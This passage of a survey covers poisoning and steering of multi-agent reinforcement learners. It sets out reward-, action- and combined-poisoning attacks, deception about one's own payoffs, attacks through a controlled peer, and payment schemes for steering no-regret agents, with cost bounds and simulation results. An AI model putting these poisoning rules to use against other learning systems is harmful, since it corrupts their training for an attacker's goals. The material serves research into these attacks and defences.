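The deviation is better by 0.44 because it usually leads to the good state, where the attacker has to leave the reward for joint defection unchanged. The way to close the gap with the least total change to rewards is to lower that reward from 0.9 to 0.35. Agents who follow the target reach the good state in a tenth of episodes, so this changes rewards by an average of 0.055 per agent per episode, or a total of 110,000 for both agents over a million episodes. Fading weights don't help, because the gap stays at 0.44 however long the agents play.

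An attacker that remembers the first step might avoid the problem by cutting an agent's second reward only if that agent deviated in the first. The theorem doesn't cover this because it applies only to attacks that depend on the current step, state and actions. But the method might not work on many learners. An agent that keeps a single value estimate for the good state would average its punished and unpunished visits together, and most would be unpunished once it usually followed the target.

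The same limits appear with a single learner. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that when rewards are bounded, changing only rewards or only actions does not guarantee success, but an attacker who combines the two can succeed with total changes of only order √T.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether an attacker can steer a single learner in a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The test is an optimisation program that keeps the target's rewards fixed and finds the largest lead the target can have in the states it visits. If this lead is positive, the attacker can steer any no-regret learner with total reward changes that grow more slowly than T. If it isn't, such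 attacks fail even against a standard algorithm with no special defences.

A similar check works for a Nash target in a Markov game. It tests whether any agent still gains by deviating when all rewards are set to 0 except the target's rewards in the states the target reaches. In the two-step game, an agent still gains 0.44 by deviating.

### Targets that one kind of change can install

Liu and Lai also describe targets for which changing only rewards is enough. Their reward attack extends a simple rule from one-shot games. An agent that plays its target action receives the target's usual reward, even if others deviate. An agent that deviates at step h receives that reward minus

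ι + (H − h) × D,

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game. The second term cancels the most an agent could gain later by steering towards a better state. Every target action is then better by at least ι, whatever the others do.

The target's reward must be large enough to stay at or above 0 after all this is subtracted. In a ten-step game, the first-step reward must be at least 9D + ι. Since no reward exceeds 1, D must be less than 1/9, so all the average rewards in the game must be nearly the same. This condition could be relaxed a little by defining D as the range of the target's rewards instead of all rewards, because agents who comply receive only the target's rewards.

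The action attack requires that, in every state and step, some joint action is worse for every agent than the target. If any agent deviates, the attacker replaces the whole joint action with the target with probability 1/2 + k/(2n), where k is the number of the n agents that complied, and with the worse joint action otherwise. With two agents, the environment receives the target 50% of the time if both deviate, 75% of the time if one does, and always if neither does. Each agent therefore does better by complying, but this incentive shrinks as the number of agents grows.

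### Combining both kinds of change

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can use a much simpler rule:

1. If an agent chooses its target action, leave its action and reward alone.
2. If it chooses anything else, replace its action with the target action and its reward with 0.

The environment now always receives the target joint action, so no agent can influence which state comes next. This removes the obstacle in the two-step game, because cooperating in the first step no longer leads to the good state and only lowers the agent's reward from 0.2 to 0.

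Under this rule, each agent's reward depends only on the state and its own choice, so every agent faces a single-agent problem, however the others learn. The target action is dominant as long as the target gives every agent a positive reward in every state and step. Liu and Lai call the smallest of these rewards R_min, and it acts as the margin. In the two-step game, R_min is 0.1.

As in one-shot games, regret divided by the margin bounds the number of deviations, so if each agent's regret is at most Reg, the n agents deviate at most n × Reg/R_min times in total. Each deviation adds at most 2 to the attack cost, 1 for the action and up to 1 for the reward.

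This attacker needs to know the target policy but nothing about the rewards or transitions. However, it needs a great deal of control, because it effectively carries out that policy itself from the first episode. The agents' learning only reduces how often it has to intervene.

### What the attacker has to know

Liu and Lai distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole game. A gray-box attacker knows only its target policy. A black-box attacker knows neither, but it receives its own reward after every step and wants the agents to maximise that reward. It might, for example, want to help one agent at the expense of the rest.

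| Attacker | What it changes | Main requirement | Loss at most | Cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Rewards | Target rewards are high and D is small | n × Reg/ι | n² × Reg/ι |
| White-box | Actions | Some joint action is worse for everyone | 2n² × Reg/Δ | 2n³ × Reg/Δ |
| Gray-box | Both | Target rewards are positive | n × Reg/R_min | 2n × Reg/R_min |
| Black-box | Both | Rewards are positive under the policy it finds | Order K^(2/3) | Order K^(2/3) |

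Here Δ is the smallest amount by which the target beats the bad joint action. The bound for the action attack also requires the gaps at each step to be at least as large as all later gaps combined, which is hard to satisfy in a long game.

The first three rows apply to any agents whose regret grows more slowly than T in every Markov game. Regret is now measured against the best fixed policy instead of the best fixed action. If regret grows as √T, so do the loss and the cost. The gray-box attack needs only low regret in single-agent problems, because it turns each agent's problem into a single-agent one.

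The black-box result is for one algorithm, V-learning, in which each agent learns separately. The attacker begins by exploring for τ episodes. It overrides the agents' actions to try out policies of its own, and gives the agents a reward of 1 whatever they do. It then picks the best policy it has found and switches to the gray-box attack. (The printed formula for this second phase leaves deviating actions unchanged, but the text describes it as the same attack.)

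This attacker's loss is the reward it misses, not the number of times the agents deviate. Exploring for τ episodes adds a loss proportional to τ. The policy it then chooses falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to 1/√τ per episode, or K/√τ over K episodes. The two losses balance when τ is about K^(2/3), which is 10,000 episodes out of a million.

### Simulated attacks on online learners

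Liu and Lai tested three of the attacks on V-learning agents in the two-step game. When the target was to defect everywhere, the loss and cost of the reward-only and action-only attacks grew in proportion to T, while those of the combined attack grew more slowly. All three attacks worked with an easier target, in which the agents cooperate in the first step and in the bad state, and defect only in the good state. Over the million episodes plotted, no attack had a loss above 12,000, out of four million individual choices.

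In a second experiment, three robots collected empty cans for six steps per episode. Each robot had a high or low battery and could act cautiously or aggressively. The attacker wanted either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the other two robots' rewards. Over ten million episodes, in which the robots made 180 million individual choices, the total cost stayed below nine million for both the gray-box and black-box attacks.

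The black-box theorem does not guarantee this result. With six steps and eight states, its bound on the loss after ten million episodes is still far above the largest possible loss, so the practical evidence for this attack comes from one small simulation.

Some attackers may be able to reach only one agent. *Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies strongly monotone games, which have only one Nash equilibrium and algorithms that converge to it. By corrupting what a single agent observes about its own payoffs, an attacker can make all the agents converge somewhere else. The total corruption needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. This attack drives agents away from an equilibrium, which is easier than making them settle on a chosen one.

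### Lying about one's own rewards

An attacker that can't change anyone's rewards may still be able to lie about its own. In *Inception*, McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a two-player game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker knows both players' true rewards, while the victim knows its own but has only a false account of the attacker's, which might come from the attacker or from fake news.

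In their example, the victim chooses a row and the attacker chooses a column. The victim's reward comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

With honest information, the victim expects Left and plays Down, so the attacker gets 0. This is one of several Nash equilibria, although the paper calls it the only one. In the others, the attacker sometimes plays Right but still gets 0.

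Now suppose the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers Right. The victim plays Up, expecting a reward of 1. The attacker plays Left and gets 5, its highest possible reward, while the victim gets 0.

The attack assumes only that the victim expects the attacker to play a strictly dominant action if it appears to have one. To find a good lie, the attacker goes through its actions one at a time. For each, it works out how the victim would respond if that action seemed dominant, assumes the worst if the victim has several best responses, and finds its own best reply. It then picks the lie that earns it the most. In a Markov game, it repeats this at every state, working backwards from the last step. McMahan and colleagues prove that the whole calculation takes polynomial time. A more complicated lie, under which no action looked dominant, might earn the attacker more.

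A victim can protect itself by ignoring what it hears and maximising its worst-case reward. In the example, it would play Up half the time and guarantee itself an average of 0.5. The attacker could still play Left and average 2.5, which is more than it would get against a victim that knew the truth.

Lying gives the attacker much less control than editing rewards. The victim will only play a best response to something the attacker might do, so no lie can make it choose a dominated action. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a lie can't persuade the other prisoner to cooperate. A successful lie also may not lead to an equilibrium of the real game. A victim that played repeatedly would soon notice that the attacker never chose Right, and would have a reason to change its behaviour.

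### Acting through a peer

An attacker can also influence a learner by controlling another agent that it interacts with. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker replaces the usual policy of the victim's peer during the victim's training. The victim's rewards and the rules of the environment stay the same, but the victim learns to respond to different behaviour. The paper measures the attacker's effort by how far the peer's policy moves from its usual one.

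Suppose the peer can choose A or B, and the victim can choose A, B or neither. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for picking the other option, and r for choosing neither. The peer normally chooses A, so the victim does too.

The attacker wants the victim to choose neither. Its best option is to have the peer randomise equally between A and B, which lowers the victim's expected reward for guessing to 0.5. The attack can therefore achieve a margin of ι only if r is at least 0.5 + ι. If r is 0.7 and ι is 0.1, the peer can choose either one up to 60% of the time. If r is 0.4, no policy for the peer will work, but an attacker who could edit rewards could succeed by raising r.

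Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, which makes it difficult in larger environments. The peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim reaches each state, and the conditions for success multiply these two effects. If the peer has no influence on transitions and the victim visits every state under the target policy, the attacker can find the least-cost policy efficiently.

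The paper's main algorithm uses this special case. It calculates how often the victim visits each state, holds those frequencies fixed while it improves the peer's policy slightly, then recalculates them and repeats. The steps are small because a large change to the peer's policy could make the old frequencies badly wrong.

They tested the algorithm in two small environments. In the first, two agents move through nine states by choosing left or right, and the victim earns 5 when their choices match and loses 5 when they don't. By default, the peer always chooses left, and the attacker wants the victim always to choose right. In the second, the victim manages a warehouse with room for nine items, the peer controls demand, and the attacker wants the victim to restock to seven items.

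The algorithm found attacks that changed the peer's policy much less than simple attacks did, such as having the peer always choose the action "right". The attack required larger changes when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time, and with too little control the algorithm found no solution.

Mohammadi and colleagues also trained neural-network policies for environments in which the victim tries to reach a goal and the attacker tries to make it stop some distance away. The peer can block the victim's path on a line but not in a plane, so in the plane the victim's reward includes a penalty for getting close to the peer. When the training objective put enough weight on success, the attack brought the victim closer to the target policy than random or hand-written peers did.

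This method gets one learner to adopt a target policy. The attacker chooses the peer's policy directly, so the peer needs no incentive to follow it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave larger groups to future work, because the attacker would then have to predict which equilibrium the other agents would reach.

### A tempting cube

*Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025), a late-breaking conference report, describes a much cruder attack on simulated four-legged robots that are learning to walk towards a target. The robots earn a reward of up to 1 per step for moving at the right speed and facing the right way, plus 1 for reaching the target. The attacker adds a cube to the arena. When any robot touches it, every robot on the team of up to ten receives 100, and the cube jumps to another position.

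According to the report's abstract, the robots give up on walking properly and rush to the cube. This is plausible, since one touch earns at least as much reward as 100 steps of perfect walking. But the project page gives no measurements; its results table is empty and its plot is a placeholder. A second page for the same report describes a different experiment, with corrupted rewards in a fleet of taxis, and also gives no numbers.

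Even if the attack works as described, it achieves far less than installing a joint policy. The attacker only wants robots to touch the cube and doesn't specify what each robot should do in each state. Because the reward is shared, one robot could chase the cube while the other nine collected the bonus and kept walking.

The cube would require large changes to the rewards by the measures used for the other attacks. With ten robots, every touch adds 1,000 to the total reward, so the attacker adds the most reward when the attack is working best. A reward of 100 is also far outside the normal range. The report calls the attack physically realisable, but placing a real cube in the arena would achieve nothing unless the attacker could also make the reward system reward the robots for touching it.

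## Steering agents with payments

Some designers cannot fine agents and can only promise them money on top of what the game already pays. Monderer and Tennenholtz work out the least such a designer has to pay to steer the agents. They assume that the designer can see which actions the agents take and that the agents trust it to keep its promises.

### Promises that never come due

In the main example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that uses a provider alone gets a payoff of 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both agents choose the same provider, each gets half that payoff.

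| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The designer wants agent 1 to use the fast provider and agent 2 to use the slow one. That is already a Nash equilibrium, but so is the reverse. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's solution, the designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow.

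| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now dominant for agent 1, and slow is dominant for agent 2. They end up in the top right cell, where the designer promised no payment and so pays nothing. Smaller promises would also work, as long as the promise to agent 1 is above 1 and the promise to agent 2 is above 4.

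The same idea gives the least payment for any single target profile. If some other agent has left the target, the designer can promise as much as it likes, because that outcome won't happen. At the target itself, it has to match the best that each agent could get by deviating alone:

least payment = Σ over agents i of max over actions x of [R_i(x, others' target actions) − R_i(target)].

The maximum includes the target action, so no term is negative. The designer can therefore secure a pure profile at no cost exactly when every term is zero, that is, when the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

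To sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the designer has to pay each prisoner 2, or 4 in total each time they cooperate, because each could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. It also has to promise more than 1 to a prisoner who cooperates with a defector, but it never pays that. If the designer could instead sufficiently reduce the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, it would not have to pay anything.

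The formula allows ties because Monderer and Tennenholtz require only weak dominance, meaning that the target action is never worse than an alternative and is better in at least one case. Requiring a margin of 1 raises the cost for the prisoners from 4 to 6.

Private information can make the problem unsolvable. In another example, an agent has one of two private types, and the designer can't tell which. To get the behaviour it wants, the designer must pay the first type at least 7 more for action U than for action D, and the second type at least 1 more for D than for U, so no single pair of payments works for both.

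### When several outcomes would do

The formula is easy to compute because the designer has named one target. A designer who would accept several actions from an agent has a harder problem, as a small game from Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, illustrates:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The designer wants the column agent to choose Left and will accept either A or C from the row agent, so it has to make B a dominated action. It can do this by adding either 1 to the row agent's payoff for A against Left or 2 to its payoff for C against Left. It also promises the column agent 0.1 for choosing Left against B, which breaks the tie with Right. The designer never pays this 0.1 because the row agent doesn't choose B, so the cheaper plan costs 1.

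In a larger game, the designer has to choose which acceptable action will dominate each unwanted one. Chen and colleagues prove that this choice makes the general problem NP-hard, even with two agents and a budget of zero. The problem remains NP-hard with many agents when each has only two actions and a payoff that depends on only three other agents.

Monderer and Tennenholtz had already claimed that the problem was NP-hard, but later researchers found an error in their proof. Monderer and Tennenholtz also gave a fast algorithm for a variant in which every acceptable action must stay undominated. That algorithm doesn't always find the minimum cost, and Chen and colleagues prove that the variant is also NP-hard. These results don't affect designers who have a single target profile.

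### Paying agents who learn

Agents who have to learn the game also cost the designer money while they explore. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a designer who knows the game and a limit on the agents' regret, but nothing else about how they learn. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the target is a pure Nash equilibrium. The designer succeeds if its average payment and the share of rounds in which agents deviate from the target both tend to zero.

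Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises don't quite achieve this, because a no-regret learner can keep choosing an action that ties with the target. Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus α. In a one-shot game, an agent that plays its target action receives

- α if all the others play theirs
- 1 + α if anyone else doesn't.

An agent that deviates receives no payment. If the others comply, the target action is already at least as good as any alternative, and the bonus makes it better by at least α. If another agent deviates, the extra 1 makes up for the most the agent could lose by playing its target action, and the bonus again makes that action better by at least α.

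A larger bonus reduces deviations but increases payments. Ma and colleagues' designer faces the same trade-off when the target is an agent's worst outcome. If regret grows as √T, the best compromise is again α = T^(−1/4), and total payments grow as T^(3/4). The average payment per round and the share of rounds that miss the target both shrink as T^(−1/4).

A designer can do better if the target is a strict Nash equilibrium, since the game then supplies the margin. The stag hunt used by Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, is an example:

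| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Gather** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting already earns an agent 1 more than gathering when the other agent hunts. If the designer promises 3 to anyone who hunts alone, hunting also earns 1 more when the other agent gathers. The designer then pays only in rounds with exactly one hunter. If each agent's regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, the two have gathered at most 2,000 times in total, and the designer has paid at most 6,000, or 0.006 per round. The total payment now grows only as √T.

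### Why a fixed budget fails

The designer's total payments have to keep growing. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents can coordinate on a good or a bad equilibrium. Suppose the designer can spend at most M in total. The agents stay at the bad equilibrium unless the promised payments would give one of them a reason to leave. When that happens, they play a combination of actions that costs the designer more than 1/2, then return to the bad equilibrium. The designer can afford this fewer than 2M times.

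The agents still count as no-regret learners. For the first M² rounds, they play an equilibrium of whatever game the designer offers, so they have no regret. After that, √T is at least M. The regret from the later rounds is at most proportional to 2M, so it is at most of order √T.

A designer who assumes only that agents have low regret can't rule these out, even though they behave as if they were trying to use up the budget. Real learners may be much easier to steer.

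### What the designer can see

In a sequential game, the agents move in turn and may not know everything that has happened. A designer who sees their complete strategies knows what each would have done in situations that never arose, and can then compensate each agent for the others' deviations. The results are the same as for one-shot games. Seeing complete strategies is realistic if, for example, users submit programs that an administrator can read.

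A designer who sees only the moves the agents actually make may need very large payments. Zhang and colleagues show this with a version of the stag hunt for n agents:

- With probability n/(n + 1), one randomly chosen agent acts alone and gets 1/2 for Hare or 0 for Stag.
- Otherwise, the agents choose in turn, starting with a random one. They all get 1 if everyone chooses Stag, but the first Hare ends the round with nothing for anyone.

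An agent never knows which of these situations it is in. Suppose everyone chooses Hare, and the designer wants one agent to switch to Stag. The agent acts alone with probability 1/(n + 1), so switching would lower its payoff by an average of 1/2 × 1/(n + 1). The designer could pay the agent for choosing Stag when it acts alone, but would have to keep paying at the target, where it acts alone just as often.

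The only other opportunity comes when the agent moves first in a joint hunt and the next agent chooses Hare. This happens with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so the payment has to be at least n/2. With 100 agents, that is 50 times the highest reward in the game. So no fixed limit on payments is high enough for every game.

If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering becomes possible again. The designer pays a small bonus when everyone complies and a large amount to those who have complied when someone else hasn't. These are the guaranteed rates when regret grows as √T:

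| Setting | Largest single payment | Average payment | Increase in rounds needed to cut the average tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, or a sequential game with complete strategies visible | Constant | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Same, but the designer works out the best target during play | Constant | T^(−1/6) | 1 million times |
| Sequential game with only actual moves visible | Grows as T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | 100 million times |

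The simulated agents did much better than these rates suggest. Zhang and colleagues used a fast no-regret algorithm, CFR+, in small versions of poker, Battleship, a smuggling game and a ride-sharing game. They computed the best equilibrium in advance and let the agents play ten rounds without payments before steering them. In most cases, the agents reached the exact target in a finite number of rounds with a payment limit of 8 or less. Larger payments made them converge faster. The goal was a specific equilibrium, but the test measures only what happens in play, so the agents could still have off-target plans for situations they never reached.

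### Mixed targets need advice

Payments alone can't guarantee that agents settle on a mixed equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues consider two agents who each get 1 for matching and −1 for not matching, and a designer who wants them to randomise equally. If the game with payments has a pure equilibrium, the agents can always play it. Either they match, which isn't what the designer wants, or the designer has to make substantial payments to stop them.

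The designer can solve this by giving agents advice as well as money. The designer draws a random recommendation for each agent. Following the recommendation is then a single strategy in an enlarged game, so the designer can reward it like any other pure strategy. This works for every Nash or correlated equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz had earlier used a similar method to implement mixed and correlated equilibria at no cost in one-shot games.

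### When the designer doesn't know the game

So far, the designer has needed to know the agents' rewards to calculate the payments. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) gives an algorithm that starts with no information about these rewards and learns them by watching how no-regret agents respond to payments. It can recover only the differences in reward between an agent's actions, since adding the same amount to the reward for every action doesn't affect behaviour. The designer needs only these differences. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the game and as 1/ε² with the error ε, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

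*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) extends this approach to games with hidden information. The designer aims for the best correlated equilibrium in which agents receive each recommendation only when they have to act on it. It uses some rounds to learn the agents' incentives and the others to steer, adjusting its recommendations as its estimates improve. Total payments grow more slowly than the number of rounds T. The paper measures the designer's success against the value of the best equilibrium without payments, so its guarantee concerns the outcome's value rather than a joint policy chosen in advance.

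### When the designer doesn't know how the agents learn

The results for no-regret learners cover any agent with low regret, including those that drain the budget. A designer who knows more about the agents can spend less. In the stag hunt above, hunting has the higher payoff whenever the other agent hunts more than two thirds of the time. If the agents gradually shift towards the action with the higher payoff, the designer can stop paying once both are past that threshold, so a fixed budget is enough.

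Huang and colleagues study agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards. People often give extra weight to recent experience, which is one reason to study such agents. The designer has T steps and can't restart the agents, but it has a list of possible learning rules and can simulate each one.

When the designer knows the rule, it can choose payments that move the agents steadily towards the target. Suppose the agents use natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by e^(γA), where A is the action's advantage over the agent's average and γ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities. The designer sets the payments so that, apart from a constant,

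A = log(target probability / current probability).

The new policy is then proportional to (current)^(1−γ) × (target)^γ, and the gap between their logarithms shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.1, the gap falls tenfold in about 22 steps. The designer can avoid negative payments by adding the same amount to the payment for every action. Huang and colleagues prove that, if T and the payment limit are large enough, this approach gets the agents as close to the target as desired from any starting policy that gives every action some probability.

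Only the final policy counts in this result, and the target doesn't have to be an equilibrium. If it isn't, the agents will start to move away from it when the payments stop.

When several learning rules are possible, the designer can tell the rules apart by how the agents react. Huang and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt with agents whose average step size was either 0.7 or 1.0. A run succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of the best total reward, which requires both agents to hunt almost all the time.

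| Payment strategy | Success, slow agents | Cost, slow agents | Success, fast agents | Cost, fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow agents | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast agents | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its belief about the agents | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

With fast agents, the adaptive strategy costs about a quarter less than always assuming that agents are slow, but it fails more often when they are slow.

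When the agents could be following any of many learning rules, the designer first experiments to identify the right one and then treats it as known. Huang and colleagues tried this with ten agents, where the designer benefits only if all ten choose A. Each agent starts with a one-third chance of choosing A, so at first all ten do so about once in 59,000 rounds. Some agents are greedy, meaning they learn more slowly when payments are high, and there are 3^10 possible combinations of agent types. Well-chosen experiments identified the types almost perfectly in 30 steps, while random ones took more than 300. The final results were close to those of a designer who knew the types from the start.

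In *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024) fit a polynomial to a few observations of how the agents' strategies change, so they don't need a list of rules. Because many polynomials would fit so little data, they keep only those under which probabilities stay valid and agents move towards higher rewards. The designer uses the fitted model to plan several steps of incentives, applies the first, observes the agents and plans again.

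In a stag hunt, this method needed only four observations. Over 100 starting points, the agents' final probability of hunting was within about 0.0002 of the target on average. Two other ways of fitting the model, one of them a small neural network, missed the target by 0.66 and 0.78 and had control costs more than 20 times as high.

Canyakmaz and colleagues also aimed for mixed equilibria without giving advice. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because Canyakmaz and colleagues' agents follow a fixed rule that the designer can learn. In matching pennies, the players ended an average of 0.10 away from the target probability of 0.5, even with 50 observations. In a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors, the method reached the equal mix from one starting point after 11 observations, but in that game the designer could lower payoffs as well as raise them.

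### Very large populations

Tracking every agent is impractical in a large population. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses a mean-field game, in which each agent's reward depends on its own state and action and on how the whole population is distributed. The designer sets payments based on that distribution.

Suppose drivers have no preference between two routes, and the designer wants half of them on each. Currently, 70% take route A. The rule pays each driver the target share for their route minus its current share, plus the largest gap between target and current shares on any route. Adding this gap, here 0.2, ensures that no payment is negative. Drivers on A get 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0, and drivers on B get 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. As the shares even out, the payment for B also falls to zero.

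In each round, the population's regret for not matching the target equals the squared distance from it, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Total regret of order √T therefore means that the average distance and the average payment both shrink as T^(−1/4).

The designer may not know how actions lead from one state to another. In Widmer and colleagues' method, the designer aims for the best outcome that still seems possible and collects data as the agents move towards it. The designer revises the target only when the data for some state and action have doubled, so the number of revisions grows as log T. The agents need low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just overall, because otherwise they could respond to the first target and ignore later ones. Apart from logarithmic factors, the rate is still T^(−1/4).

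These results assume that the agents have no rewards of their own. If they do, and the designer doesn't know them, the designer's average payment may not approach zero. Widmer and colleagues cancel the existing rewards by topping up every option to the maximum, and they prove only that the cost beyond this top-up becomes negligible. The top-up itself can be more than is needed. For example, if an equilibrium already gives each agent 2 in a game whose highest reward is 5, the top-up costs 3 per agent in every round, although Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives a cost of zero for that equilibrium. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper ways to offset the rewards may exist.

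### From neural networks to language models

Earlier work on incentives for learning agents usually maximised an objective instead of specifying a target joint policy. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) treats the incentives as a set of adjustable numbers, w, and studies how the designer's objective changes as the agents respond to w. Part of its analysis requires that small changes in w have small effects on behaviour. This is a strong condition in games with several equilibria, where a slightly larger payment can move everyone from one equilibrium to another.

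*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adjusts the incentives while the agents learn. After the agents update their policies and play again, the designer calculates how slightly different incentives would have changed that update and its results, which requires a copy of the agents' learning rule. The method improves the designer's objective step by step and does not target a specific joint policy.

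Huang and colleagues also steered neural-network agents in a stag hunt on a grid. The agents saw the grid as an image and had policies with thousands of parameters, while the designer saw only the agents' recent moves. The agents learned to chase hares without payments and the stag with payments. This shows that the agents reached a better equilibrium, but the test didn't require a particular action in every state.

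Payments can also come from the other players. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies users of no-regret agents who can pay one another's agents. It calls a game stable if no user gains by paying when nobody else does. The prisoner's dilemma isn't stable. One user can let their own agent defect and pay the other agent 1.1 to cooperate. Against a defector, the other agent then gets 1.1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The first user gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 1, but the agents still don't reach mutual cooperation. A player who can't pay may still be able to influence the others through its own moves, which *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies.

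*CoopEval* (2026) tests whether language-model agents cooperate more in one-shot social dilemmas when they can make contracts or use a mediator. In one version, the agents can sign contracts that attach payments between players to particular actions. In another, they can delegate their decision to a mediator, which chooses actions according to how many players have delegated. No outside designer pays the agents to adopt a chosen profile in either version.

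Language models may not respond to payments as the theory assumes. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tested four small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families in a game with a "Green Transition" equilibrium and a "Tragedy" equilibrium. When the models had assigned personas, they reached Green Transition in over 99% of cases, whether or not they could see the payoffs. Only the Qwen models clearly adapted to the payoffs, and only when the researchers removed the personas and stated the payoffs explicitly. Larger current models may behave differently. An agent that keeps ignoring a better-paid action has regret that grows in proportion to T, so the guarantees for no-regret learners don't apply to it.

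## How the cost grows with the number of agents

The cost of making a target dominant can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In their paper on offline reward poisoning, Wu and colleagues derive bounds on an attacker's cost, defined as the total change to all recorded rewards.

Their simplest bound applies to every dataset. No reward can move by more than 2b, so if the attack is possible at all, its least cost is between 0 and

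N_max × H × |S| × n × A^n × 2b,

where each of the n agents has A actions, H is the number of steps, |S| is the number of states, and N_max is the largest number of entries for any state, step and joint action. The cost is 0 if the target is already dominant by a wide enough margin.

### Dominance gaps

A sharper bound depends on how far the target is from being dominant. Take one agent and one combination of actions by the others. The dominance gap is

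max over other actions x of [R_i(x, others' actions) + ρ] − [R_i(target action, others' actions) − ρ] + ι,

or zero if this is negative. It is the amount by which the attacker would have to raise the average reward for the target action if it changed nothing else. In the prisoner's dilemma with ι = 1 and no uncertainty, each prisoner has a gap of 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 against a cooperator and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 against a defector. The four gaps add up to 10, which is the cost of making cooperation dominant.

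Write Δ for the sum of all the gaps in a one-step game. Moving an average by 1 requires a total change equal to the number of matching entries, so

N_min × Δ ≤ least cost ≤ N_max × Δ,

where N_min is the smallest number of entries for any state and joint action. Wu and colleagues also include a small correction in Δ, for cases where the limit b stops the attacker from raising the target action far enough and it has to lower several alternatives instead.

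If every joint action appears equally often, the lower and upper bounds are equal and give the exact cost. With uneven data, the bounds can be far apart. For example, the prisoners' dataset with 90 rounds of each matching outcome and 10 of each mixed outcome has a lower bound of 100 and an upper bound of 900. The true minimum is 100, because each gap involves one of the rare mixed outcomes, so the attacker needs to edit only those.

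### From one step to many

An attacker facing a Markov game could start by treating each step as a separate game. Wu and colleagues prove that the least cost for the whole game is at most

sum of the separate costs + 2b × nH|S|N_max + H² × ρ_max × n|S|A^n × N_max.

The second term is large enough to cover resetting every agent's reward for the target joint action in every state and step, which can make all states equally valuable to agents that follow the target. The third term accounts for uncertainty about later rewards.

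The general lower bound is much weaker, at only the cost of the last step, because the game's transitions may already favour the target at earlier steps. In the two-step prisoner's dilemma, for example, prisoners who both cooperate at the first step collect 3 each at the second step instead of 1. This later reward reduces the cost of making cooperation dominant at the first step from 10 to 6. The lower bound is 0 because the prisoners have nothing to decide at the last step.

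Uncertainty about transitions can remove this advantage. Suppose the agents think it possible that every state is equally likely to come next, whatever they do. The attack has to work in that game too, where later rewards can't help. The total cost is then at least the sum of the separate costs, which is 10 for the prisoners.

### The worst case

The most expensive dataset is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Every agent's recorded reward is −b when it plays its target action and b when it plays anything else. An alternative could then be worth as much as b + ρ and the target action as little as −b − ρ, so every gap is

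(b + ρ) − (−b − ρ) + ι = 2b + 2ρ + ι.

No gap can be larger. Each agent has one gap for every combination of the others' actions, which makes n × A^(n−1) gaps in each state and step. Wu and colleagues extend this example to several steps by using identical states and uniform transitions, so that each step has to be poisoned separately. The cost is at least

N_min × H × |S| × n × A^(n−1) × (2b + 2ρ + ι).

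The table applies this formula to a game with one state and one step, in which each agent has two actions. Each joint action appears once in the data, and b = 1, ρ = 0.05 and ι = 0.1.

| Agents | Joint actions | Recorded rewards | Lower bound on cost | Cost per recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 176 | 1.1 |
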